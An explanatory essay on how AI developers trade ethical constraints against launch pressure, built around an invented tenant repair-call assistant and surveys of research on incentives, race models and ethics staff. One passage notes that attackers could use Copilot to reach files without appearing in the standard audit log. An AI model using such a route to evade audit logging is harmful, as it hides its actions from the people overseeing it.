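# Ethical AI design in practice: how developers balance innovation against ethical constraints

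## How AI products are built and where ethical limits enter

AI product development turns a model, a program that learns from data, into something people use, such as a chatbot or a system that ranks job applications. The companies that do this also limit what their products do and how their staff may build them. For example, a chatbot may refuse to give instructions for self-harm, or a team may leave medical records out of its training data even though they would improve the model. Such a limit is an ethical constraint if the company adopts it to avoid harming or wronging people, and the industry calls setting and checking such limits responsible AI. Practitioners, meaning everyone who builds, designs, manages or reviews AI systems in a company, also face deadlines, growth targets and competitors' launches. Many constraints barely interfere with these goals, but when one would delay work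 by weeks or lose customers, someone has to decide whether to accept that.

In this invented case, a software company is building a phone assistant for landlords. Tenants ring to report repairs, and the assistant transcribes each call, marks it urgent or routine, and alerts the on-call crew to the urgent ones. Three weeks before launch, a tester finds that the model wrongly marks as routine 5% of urgent calls from native English speakers and 18% of those from non-native speakers. Only one urgent call in eight comes from a non-native speaker, so the overall miss rate is 6.6%, which meets the team's target of 8% or less. Collecting new recordings and retraining would take about ten weeks. A competitor has announced a similar product, and two customers have signed contracts that name the launch date.

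The team has options besides launching or waiting. It could lower the score at which the model marks a call urgent, which would catch more burst pipes but also wake the crew for more dripping taps. It could send non-native speakers to a human operator, though the software would have to guess from their voices who they are. It could start with one small landlord and watch the results. How many of these options remain three weeks before launch depends on decisions people made months earlier, probably without thinking of them as ethical.

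### From the first idea to a trained model

In most software companies, the product manager picks the problem to solve. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026), which draws on existing research to explain technology companies to social workers, describes a manager who decides which user problem the team takes up next, in what order it builds features, and whether the released version did its job. Teams often define success in numbers, called "objectives and key results", and the manager is accountable for them. The broadest constraint can be set at this stage, when the team can still decide whether a model should rank emergencies at all. The repair team could have used AI only for transcription and left a person to judge urgency. But if the key result is to halve the hours that dispatchers work, that option is ruled out before anyone trains a model.

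The team then has to turn the business goal into a technical problem. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), a review of governance tools, assigns this step to a group that includes product managers, designers and compliance experts. The goal can easily change during this step. For example, "wake the crew for real emergencies" can become "predict the label that dispatchers gave to past calls". If dispatchers used to misunderstand non-native speakers, the model will learn their mistakes as correct answers.

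Researchers disagree somewhat about how much power product managers have. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Earlier research had described product managers as gatekeepers, because engineers and ethics staff have to convince them before anything happens. The managers saw themselves as guardrails, upholding standards that leadership had set. People seldom overstate their own responsibility, so the managers may have more power than they reported. Still, the two descriptions are compatible, because a manager may be free to drop a feature but not to miss a quarterly target by doing so. Yoo and colleagues likewise describe product managers as relying on influence, without formal authority over the engineers and designers on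 their team.

Next, data scientists and engineers choose the training data, and lawyers set the terms on which the company may collect, keep and share it. Consent and privacy are the obvious constraints, but it also matters whose data the team has. In the repair case, the engineers used recordings that the company already held from two landlords with few immigrant tenants. A lawyer confirmed that the tenants had agreed to recording, but nobody had asked the lawyer whose voices were missing. User researchers, who interview and observe the people a product is for, might have noticed, but only if somebody had sent them to talk to immigrant tenants.

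Developers can also impose constraints deliberately at this stage. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes how the company filtered explicit violence and child sexual abuse material out of the datasets for two image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, before training, so that the models would be less likely to learn to depict such content.

During training, a data scientist decides what the model optimises, which metric defines success, and the threshold at which the system acts. The 8% target in the repair case was one such choice, and a separate target for each group of callers would have exposed the failure months earlier. Engineers estimate what every change will cost, and correcting a requirement costs more the later someone notices the error. Yoo and colleagues add that a feature engineers judge expensive often drops out of the plan without anyone formally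 deciding against it. An ethical constraint can presumably drop out the same way. *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Collins, 2026) found in interviews with AI and software engineers that leadership rewarded speed over rigour.

Designers decide the order of screens, the options on each, and the defaults, which matter because most people never change them. Companies commonly judge the result by how many users finish the task. On the repair line, the designer chooses whether to tell callers at the start that they can speak to a person, or only after the assistant has failed twice. Telling them at the start would protect the callers whose requests the model interprets least accurately, but it would also send more calls to dispatchers, which the manager has promised to reduce.

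### Testing, review and release

Microsoft's account of MAI-Image-1 describes its testing in unusual detail. The team first ran the model without external safeguards and confirmed that hostile prompts could produce harmful images. It then turned on filters for prompts and generated images, tested them with its own adversarial prompts, added detectors for what the filters had missed, and repeated the process on a public benchmark. In a final round on child safety, the team found that the model could add children to images when the prompt hadn't asked for them, such as a picture of people on a trampoline. It made the filter more sensitive and accepted that this also blocked some harmless images. This ethical constraint made the product visibly, if only slightly, more restrictive, but Microsoft chose which example to publish.

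Around this point the product team usually meets an ethics specialist. The product team is the managers, engineers and designers who own the product and answer for its launch. The specialist is an employee assigned to responsible AI work who generally sits outside that team and reviews products against the company's commitments. Some companies also keep a red team, whose members deliberately attack a model to see what it will do wrong. Yoo and colleagues, citing interviews with such staff, report that their influence depends on the support the organisation gives them. In the repair case, a specialist could recommend the ten-week delay but would probably have to persuade the product manager to accept it.

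Most large companies also have a launch review, in which named people must approve a product before its release. At Microsoft, employees answer a short set of factual questions about their product, and software assigns the matching requirements. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features this way. More than 450 cases went to a stricter "Sensitive Uses" review, which covers uses that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The repair assistant would likely qualify, since a missed gas leak can kill. Microsoft's totals don't show how many products changed because of a review.

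The number of reviews a company must do affects how it can do them. Protti (2026) reports in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, does tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Even 20,000 would mean about 385 a week. In most cases, AI now does the first pass, filling in documents and flagging possible problems while engineers are still writing code. Human experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. Protti, who runs product compliance and privacy at Meta, calls this faster and more accurate but gives no error rates for either method. Earlier warnings would have helped the repair team a good deal, but it is harder to say whether an automated first pass would have compared callers by accent.

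For the most capable models, the decision is made higher up in the company. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves model releases, while applications built on those models go through separate reviews. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders recommends safeguards for models that could contribute to severe harm. The group can advise approving deployment, or ask for more evaluation or stronger protections. Company leadership may approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board provides oversight. OpenAI kept this framework as the foundation of its approach when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The final decision is therefore made by executives who also answer for revenue and growth. A framework about severe harm also would not stop an assistant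 that mishandles some tenants' calls, which would be left to the ordinary review of applications.

Companies usually release an approved product in stages and strengthen its safeguards as problems appear in use, a practice called iterative deployment. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for office workers, through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. In May, it released Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, to selected US adults, the population the team had worked with in its pre-release research. Google expands access model by model and region by region to allow time for safety work in other languages.

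The product manager commonly decides who gets the product first, and the ethical question at this stage is who bears the risk of the trial. If the repair team begins with a landlord whose tenants are nearly all native speakers, it protects the non-native speakers the model fails, but it also guarantees a successful trial because that failure can't show up.

After release, operations and safety staff take over most of the work and focus on incidents. OpenAI (2025) assigns its platform safety teams to write usage policies, monitor how people use its models and how the models behave, act against violations, and report what they learn to the teams that work on safety earlier in development. Constraints can now include restricting or withdrawing a feature. Monitoring also raises privacy concerns again, because it means keeping records of what users do, but investigations can depend on those records.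 Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to reach files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log. Microsoft could investigate only because another system had captured the activity, and the company went through more than 90 million log entries. In the repair case, a call that the model wrongly marks as routine looks like any other routine call, so somebody has to decide to look for it while the product team is already working towards its next objectives.

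### Principles, teams and the rush after 2022

Most of these checks are recent. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) takes 2018 as the year in which most technology companies began active work on responsible AI. Companies published principles early, and by 2024 Google had issued annual reports for five years on putting its own into practice (Google, 2024). Microsoft wrote the first version of its internal Responsible AI Standard in 2019 and revised it in 2022, and large companies hired specialists and built teams around such documents. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its competitors hurried to release their own generative products. Around the same time, in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, several companies dissolved or sharply cut their AI ethics teams and their trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse and harm on a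 platform, according to Yoo and colleagues. Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and has since rebuilt its Standard to cover agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

### What researchers have studied so far

Company reports show how the process is meant to run. Finding out how it runs in practice requires asking or watching the people involved, and the broadest survey of research that does this is a review by Deng and colleagues, published in August 2026. They collected 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners, with a search that closed in August 2025. Interviews were used in 106 papers, with 27 participants on average, while 28 papers used surveys and 26 used workshops; some combined methods. Only 3 used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people while they do their jobs, and only 2 ran a controlled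 experiment. Researchers therefore know a lot about what practitioners say but rather little about what they do, and have almost no experimental evidence about what would change practitioners' behavior.

Developers are becoming more aware of AI ethics. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked. In later studies, even people without responsible AI duties could explain why responsible AI mattered. Comparisons of surveys from different years are only weak evidence of this trend because the samples differ. The review includes better evidence from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and found that they perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

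The work has also become more professional. Early fairness testing typically happened after a public scandal or because one employee cared. From 2023 onwards, researchers more often found set procedures and dedicated jobs, and some practitioners' performance targets now include documentation. The invented repair company is a few years behind this practice, since it learned about its problem from one curious tester.

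Deng and colleagues found in more than 120 of the 161 papers they reviewed that companies often rank responsible AI work below other AI development. Model developers and product teams set the timelines and budgets that the people doing this work must fit into, and leaders frequently push back when it would cost money or delay a launch. Startups find the work even harder. This low priority is one source of decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy but its daily decisions don't change.

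That count is a number of papers, so it doesn't show in what share of companies or launches caution lost, or whether the ranking was wrong in any given case. The choice of participants also skews the evidence. Deng and colleagues note that research has concentrated on machine learning engineers, user researchers and responsible AI specialists. Product managers, lawyers and executives, who could explain why they chose the launch date, appear much less often. The reviewers are also close to the subject, since five of the nine work at Microsoft Research and all nine had published studies that met the criteria for inclusion. Even so, the same complaint recurs from 2019 to 2025 in both large and small companies, and it seems unlikely that so many separate groups of interviewees all misread their employers.

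The larger weakness is coverage. Most of the 161 studies concern older predictive systems, such as those that score loan applications or rank search results, and few look specifically at generative AI. Deng and colleagues also say that researchers still need to study the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and that it is unclear whether findings about documentation, accountability and organisational pressure apply there. Smith and colleagues' work on product managers, presented at a conference in June 2026, fills a little of the gap on generative AI. But the products have kept changing, and about 30% of the generative AI releases that Microsoft assessed in the year to June 2026 involved agents.

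## Theories of why teams trade caution for speed

Researchers repeatedly find that teams put launch dates ahead of responsible AI work, but they explain this in different ways. Economists look at pay and competition, sociologists at how organisations respond to outside pressure, and philosophers and psychologists at how people divide or excuse responsibility. The remedy depends on the explanation, since changing a company's bonuses does not remove the pressure from a rival's launch. Most of these theories come from research on other subjects, such as teachers' pay and the space shuttle, so they need testing on AI companies before anyone relies on them.

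### Pay and measurement

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why most employees get a fixed wage even though economic theory once recommended paying people for results. In their account, most jobs contain several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

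In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one:

pay = salary + bonus rate × measured output

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker adds effort to a task until the tiredness and lost free time from another hour would offset what she earns from it. They assume that people like working up to a point, so someone on a salary with no bonus still works a normal week and divides it between tasks as the manager asks. But if two tasks are equally tiring, any bonus for just one of them leads her to put all her effort into that one.

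Suppose an engineer on the landlords' repair assistant is content to work 40 hours a week, and working T hours costs her £5 × (T − 40)² in discomfort. An hour of building features is worth £100 to the company. An hour of testing the assistant on different kinds of callers is worth £300, but only for the first ten hours of testing each week. The company can count features, but it can't tell careful testing from careless testing.

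On a salary, the developer spends 30 hours building features and 10 hours testing. Each task produces £3,000 of value, for a total of £6,000. The company then offers her £50 for each hour's worth of features. Every hour of testing now loses her £50, so she stops testing and builds features for 45 hours, the point at which the discomfort of another hour would cancel out the bonus. Feature output rises by half, but the week's work is worth only £4,500. Even the best bonus, £100, produces just 50 hours of features worth £5,000, or £4,500 after deducting £500 for her discomfort. If the company could also measure testing and paid £100 an hour for either task, she would work 50 hours, including ten of testing, and the total would be £6,500 after the same deduction.

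More generally, when the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus for features is proportional to:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the company of a little more feature work and a little more testing. C₁₂ is how much an extra hour on features adds to the personal burden of further testing, and C₂₂ is how much an extra hour of testing adds to it. The bonus should therefore shrink as the unmeasured work becomes more valuable or competes more for the same hours. If the two tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should grow. For example, engineers could build a test suite that also makes features quicker to write.

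The theory predicts that safety work will shrink most where rewards for shipping are strong and safety is hard to measure, and that a good measure of safety would restore some of it. But people can game measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a state test to improve her rating. An engineer with a quota of safety tests could likewise choose easy ones.

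The paper's evidence is about how employers set pay. For example, fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants usually got no bonus. This fits the model, but it doesn't show what engineers do under a badly designed bonus. The engineer in the example also has no preference between tasks. One who cared about missed gas leaks might give up £50 an hour to prevent them, so it would take a larger bonus to make her stop testing.

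Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Placing an ethics specialist outside the product team is similar. The split works well only if the tasks are separate. A specialist can discover alone that the assistant fails non-native speakers, but fixing the problem takes time from engineers, whose bonuses still depend on other work.

### Competitors

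Even with sensible pay, a company may cut precautions because it fears losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than cutting precautions does.

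If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both choose complete safety, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, each has a 50% chance of success, meaning that it wins without a disaster. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its chance of success to about 54%. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where each team's chance of success has halved to 25% and the chance of disaster is 50%. They stop there because cutting to 0.4 would lower a team's chance of success to 23.8%, even though it would be more likely to win.

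The general result comes from comparing the gain and the loss from a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The extra risk only matters if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so it costs ε/n. Setting the two equal gives the equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its choice alone:

s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

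With five teams in the same race, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose complete safety. With two teams at the original level of enmity, the risk rises from a half to two thirds if each team learns its own capability, because weak teams cut precautions to stay in contention. The risk is also two thirds if both teams know each other's capability, because a leader with a close rival also cuts precautions.

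One weakness of the model is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a similar race between two states. In their model, when luck matters a lot, cutting corners gives little advantage and states take few risks. Public knowledge of capabilities is also more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. A small lead is probably less decisive in a software market, since a company that launches second can still sell its product.

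Real companies can also respond to each other during a race. *To regulate or not* (2019) spread the race over many rounds, in which safe development was slower and cost more. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modelled two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. If either firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At levels in between, either outcome is possible.

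Fudenberg and Koh conclude that secrecy makes pausing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information about rivals was harmful, partly because the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other's moves. The assumption that rivals can respond seems more realistic for companies that watch each other's releases every month.

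The number of competitors also matters in newer models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. With more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, even when they expect reaching it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. But if one firm could credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too.

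*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Firms might also hurry without a rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes only part of their incentive to competition, and the rest to their preference for earlier profits and to risks they impose on others.

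In the race models, a disaster hurts the team that causes it, which gives even a selfish team some reason for care. With ordinary products, more of the harm falls on people outside the company. When an AI repair assistant misses a gas leak, the tenant is hurt first, and the company suffers only through lawsuits, lost customers or its managers' consciences. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that high risk makes firms pause may therefore not apply to these products.

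There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more at once. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

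When a player was level with a rival and had just played safe, an unsafe choice by the rival was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of the player choosing unsafely in the next round. The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests, since it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. These analyses were done after the planned ones had failed, and the game did not involve real product launches. The results are still a reason to study whether companies shorten their testing after a competitor visibly does so.

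### Organisations

Competition doesn't explain why companies set up ethics offices and then ignore them. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because outsiders expect them. A company without a safety office looks negligent, whether or not the office would make anyone safer. But meeting these expectations can make the work less efficient, so organisations often decouple their official structure from the daily work. They avoid inspecting that work closely and trust that everyone is acting in good faith.

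This can happen without anyone lying. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) apply the theory to AI ethics staff and note that when outcomes are poorly tracked, even insiders may believe the structure works. They therefore ask separately whether ethics staff get procedures adopted and whether those procedures change products. Review totals such as Microsoft's can't show whether products changed. Better evidence would be a record of what each review changed and how long it delayed the launch.

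When outsiders' expectations become law, companies can also influence what the law comes to mean. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this legal endogeneity in *Working Law* (2016), her book on US employment discrimination law. *Let's Talk* (2019), which applies Edelman's work to financial regulation, lists three contributing factors: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies.

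*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) describes the same process in privacy law. A statute requires something vague, such as "privacy by design". Compliance staff, lawyers and software vendors interpret the requirement mainly as a way to reduce the company's legal risk, and produce training courses, audits and paper trails. Eventually, judges and regulators accept these as evidence that the company has obeyed the law. This differs from decoupling, in which a company falls short of an outside standard, because the standard itself drops to what companies already do. In the repair case, a company could come to satisfy a vague duty to test for fairness by filing a report that never compares callers by accent.

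Waldman drew on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and vendors' executives, along with product demonstrations and industry literature. These sources can show how people interpret a law, but not how much privacy users lost as a result. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had been more hopeful in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). Drawing on interviews with leading privacy officers, they argued that vague rules, combined with an active regulator, gave these officers room to go beyond formal compliance. Comparing similar companies under strict and lax regulators would help show when each account holds.

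Standards can also slip without any pressure from outsiders to look responsible. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Engineers investigated, found reasons to think the remaining safety margin was sufficient, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Each safe return seemed to confirm this, and damage that would once have alarmed them came to look normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance and argued that the managers had largely followed their own rules and had not knowingly taken reckless risks with lives.

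For an AI team, this might mean shipping once with a miss rate of 8.5% against a target of 8%, hearing no complaints, and treating 8.5% as the target next time. The danger is greater when failures are hard to see, as when the assistant files urgent calls as routine. The theory predicts that teams will drift gradually after uneventful exceptions, even with no launch bonus. It is hard to test by looking back from disasters, because every engineering project accepts some anomalies and most are harmless. Researchers would have to track exceptions from the start, including those that caused no trouble.

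### Individuals

The people in these organisations may each do their job reasonably well, but even so it can be hard to say who is responsible for a decision. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty, which arises when many officials contribute to a decision, the problem of many hands. He argued for judging people by what they contributed and what they could have known, rather than blaming only the person at the top or blaming everyone equally. On the repair team, the lawyer, the engineers and the manager each did their part, but it was nobody's job to ask whose views were missing.

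Thompson was writing about blame, so predicting behaviour requires a further psychological claim, that people check less when they expect others to check. If that claim is right, adding approvers to a launch review could weaken it, and naming one person who must answer for a particular harm should strengthen it. But an extra approver may also bring knowledge the others lack, so a fair test would keep the reviewers' expertise the same and change only who is accountable.

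The psychologist Albert Bandura offered a theory that applies to people who do see the problem. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999) argues that people normally avoid harming others because they would think badly of themselves if they did. They can set aside this restraint by giving the act a milder name, comparing it with something worse, passing responsibility to a superior or spreading it across a group. They can also justify the harm by a higher purpose, play down its effects, blame the victims or see them as less than human. A team member might call the accent failure a "known limitation", or say that the competitor's product probably does worse.

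Product managers told Smith and colleagues that they upheld standards set by leadership. Such remarks are weak evidence of moral disengagement, because the managers may have been describing their jobs accurately rather than passing on responsibility. Reasons that appear mainly after a team has chosen to launch look like excuses, but those that were given beforehand and would have changed with the facts were probably part of the decision. If the reasons are excuses, removing them, for example by telling someone that the choice is theirs alone, should also make that person more cautious.

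### The case that constraints help

All of these theories assume that caution puts the people building the product at a disadvantage. Michael Porter, who studies business strategy, and Claas van der Linde challenged this assumption for environmental rules in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995). They saw pollution as wasted material and argued that busy managers overlook ways to reduce it. According to their argument, known as the Porter hypothesis, a strict rule makes managers look for those ways, and if it sets a goal but leaves the method open, the resulting innovation can save more than compliance costs.

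Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied the same year that companies have every reason to find profitable savings without a regulator's help, so cases where regulation leads to such savings should be exceptions. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer later distinguished a weak version of the argument, in which rules stimulate some innovation, from a strong one, in which the innovation more than pays for the rules. In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), they found that higher compliance spending in US manufacturing industries was followed by more research spending, but not more patents.

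The analogy with AI is imperfect because a factory pays for the material it wastes, while the repair company doesn't automatically pay when its assistant fails a tenant. Still, the ten weeks of new recordings might also improve the assistant on noisy lines and make it attractive to larger landlords. Those gains would come after the contractual launch date, so the company could benefit over two years even though the product team missed its target. The Porter hypothesis and the theory of misdirected bonuses can therefore both be true, and only company data can show how often the gains cover the cost.

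In *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten argue that people outside a project should help shape its direction while it can still change. Under their framework, innovators should anticipate possible effects, examine their own assumptions, include the public and change course in response. They had helped apply these ideas to a British geoengineering project that planned to spray water from a balloon about a kilometre up to test technology for cooling the climate. An independent panel asked for more work on the trial's social and ethical questions before it could proceed. The research team later cancelled the trial, partly because of a patent dispute.

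The example shows that an early review can delay a project, although this one was a publicly funded experiment with no customers waiting. For product teams, the useful prediction is that a concern takes less work to address early than just before launch. Interviewing immigrant tenants before the engineers chose the recordings might have prevented the ten-week delay. But early consultation also takes time, and it can't reveal problems that only appear once a model exists.

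Finding that a team put a deadline ahead of an ethical concern would support several of these theories at once. It is more useful to compare what should change the team's decision under each theory.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask incentives | Rewards for shipping reduce safety work that is hard to measure | Teams with strong launch rewards do as much of this work as similar teams on flat pay |
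| Race model | More or closer rivals lead to less testing | Testing stays the same when rivals enter or speed up |
| Decoupling | Outside pressure produces new offices and reviews, but few changes to products | New reviews regularly change or stop launches |
| Legal endogeneity | Regulators come to accept paperwork as compliance with vague laws | Regulators keep rejecting paperwork when outcomes are poor |
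| Normalisation of deviance | Limits loosen after exceptions that cause no visible harm | Teams return to the original limit after an exception |
| Many hands | Concerns get lost when many people share approval | Naming one accountable person changes nothing |
| Moral disengagement | People take more risks with others' safety when they have an excuse | Removing the excuse doesn't change their choices |
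| Porter hypothesis | Strict but flexible constraints lead to innovation that offsets their cost | Constrained companies innovate no more, or never recover the cost |
| Responsible innovation | Early consultation prevents expensive conflicts before launch | Projects with early consultation have just as many late conflicts |

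## Interviews with ethics specialists inside companies

Ethics specialists probably see more conflicts between ethical concerns and launch dates than anyone else in a company. In four studies published between 2019 and 2024, researchers interviewed 94 people, nearly all of whom worked on AI ethics in the technology industry. Specialists gained staff, procedures and tools over those years, but at the time of the latest interviews they could still rarely make a product team give up something it wanted to keep.

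### The first ethics jobs

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at their companies or had made it a personal mission. All worked or had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and offices in California. Many struggled to say where the job belonged, because it was so new and because lawyers, researchers, designers and corporate social responsibility staff all did similar work. One interviewee, at a company that sells software to other businesses, had turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guide for screening out problematic customers.

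Companies had created these jobs largely because of scandals and outside criticism. Yet the specialists had to work within beliefs that the critics blamed for the problems, including the belief that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. A senior leader in a research division said that staff would skip an ethics process if it slowed them down without adding anything, because nothing obliged them to follow it. An executive feared that a company playing by rules that "kind of don't even exist" would lose ground to rivals. The race models start from the same fear, but an executive's fear of losing customers isn't evidence that the company has lost any.

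Metcalf and colleagues also noticed that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. Researchers and specialists at other companies therefore learn mostly from public failures, which probably makes restraint look rarer than it is.

In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and eleven volunteered to do it on top of their official jobs. Companies mostly acted after bad press or pressure from regulators, so some specialists asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go live.

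Some companies were further along and already had review boards and paid roles. But Rakova and colleagues warn that new structures can also entrench the wrong incentives, for example by rewarding engineers for complex solutions whether or not anyone needs them. At a workshop on the early findings, 13 small groups from industry, universities, government and civil society discussed a fictional AI company. Several groups wanted an absolute veto over AI systems. They also wanted the company to ask whether it needed AI at all before asking how to make it fair.

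A few years later, product teams seemed friendlier, but specialists still had little power over them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked in machine learning without an ethics role, and spent about 40 hours at industry talks, conferences and webinars. The specialists found most product teams agreeable but lacked support from senior leaders, who could have given them budgets and the authority to require changes. They relied instead on personal relationships, which company reorganisations kept breaking up; an intern at one large company had three bosses in three months.

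The same intern's team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its product unchanged than by slowing users down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company changed nothing. Speaking up could also be risky. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch, with nobody to protect him. Many interviewees thought colleagues from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure.

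Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. It is unclear which way this skews the results. People with the worst experiences may be the least free to discuss them, but satisfied specialists also have less reason to spend an hour with a researcher.

### Why measuring a problem is easier than fixing it

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States between February and July 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release and a wave of layoffs. The participants came from eight companies. Half worked in social media and half at companies that sell to businesses. Twenty-one had full-time jobs, and the rest were contractors or volunteers. The researchers accepted anyone who had done ethics work within the past three years, so that they could include people who had lost their jobs.

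Ethics staff at some of these companies had made ethics checks part of product development. Seven participants described a fixed launch review, typically with several checkpoints. Engineers had also built measures of fairness and toxicity into the systems that companies use for A/B tests, which compare versions of a product by giving them to different users. Anyone testing a change could now see its effect on fairness as well as on clicks. But one engineer said of such a measure that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

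Adding a measurement has little effect on the product team, but a fix may take its engineers' time, remove a function that customers like or delay the launch. On the landlords' repair assistant, a specialist could compare miss rates by accent in a few days if somebody had labelled the calls, while the fix would take ten weeks and might break two contracts. Even when a fix works, it is hard to show what harm it prevented. One participant contrasted this with being able to promise a 20% contribution to the team's main metric by the end of the quarter.

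Measuring is also difficult. Companies often don't know their users' race or gender, so some participants used language, region or postcode as a rough substitute. One applied scientist couldn't get test access that matched what the public would use, and had to write scripts to collect the product's output.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, measuring safety helps only if the employer then rewards people for it, and a fairness chart without a target doesn't affect anyone's bonus. Targets are also hard to set. When one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recommended fairness tools, engineers asked him whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and such questions often had no clear answer. Five of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants had tried formal arrangements with product teams, such as working agreements and shared targets. These made cooperation more consistent, but the researchers don't report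 whether the products improved.

### Short goals and long fixes

Even a team that wants to fix a problem may have no room for it in the current plan. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, product teams typically set goals for periods of two weeks to three months. They often release a minimum viable product, a first version that does just enough to be useful, and improve it later. Ethics specialists want a higher standard from the start and plan much further ahead.

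Ten weeks of recording and retraining would take up five two-week cycles, or most of a quarter. If the repair team starts three weeks before launch, the delay ruins this quarter's results and the better model only counts in a later one. By then the team has new features to build, and the fix has to compete with those too. Work that never fits into one period can be postponed this way every time, even though nobody decides to drop it.

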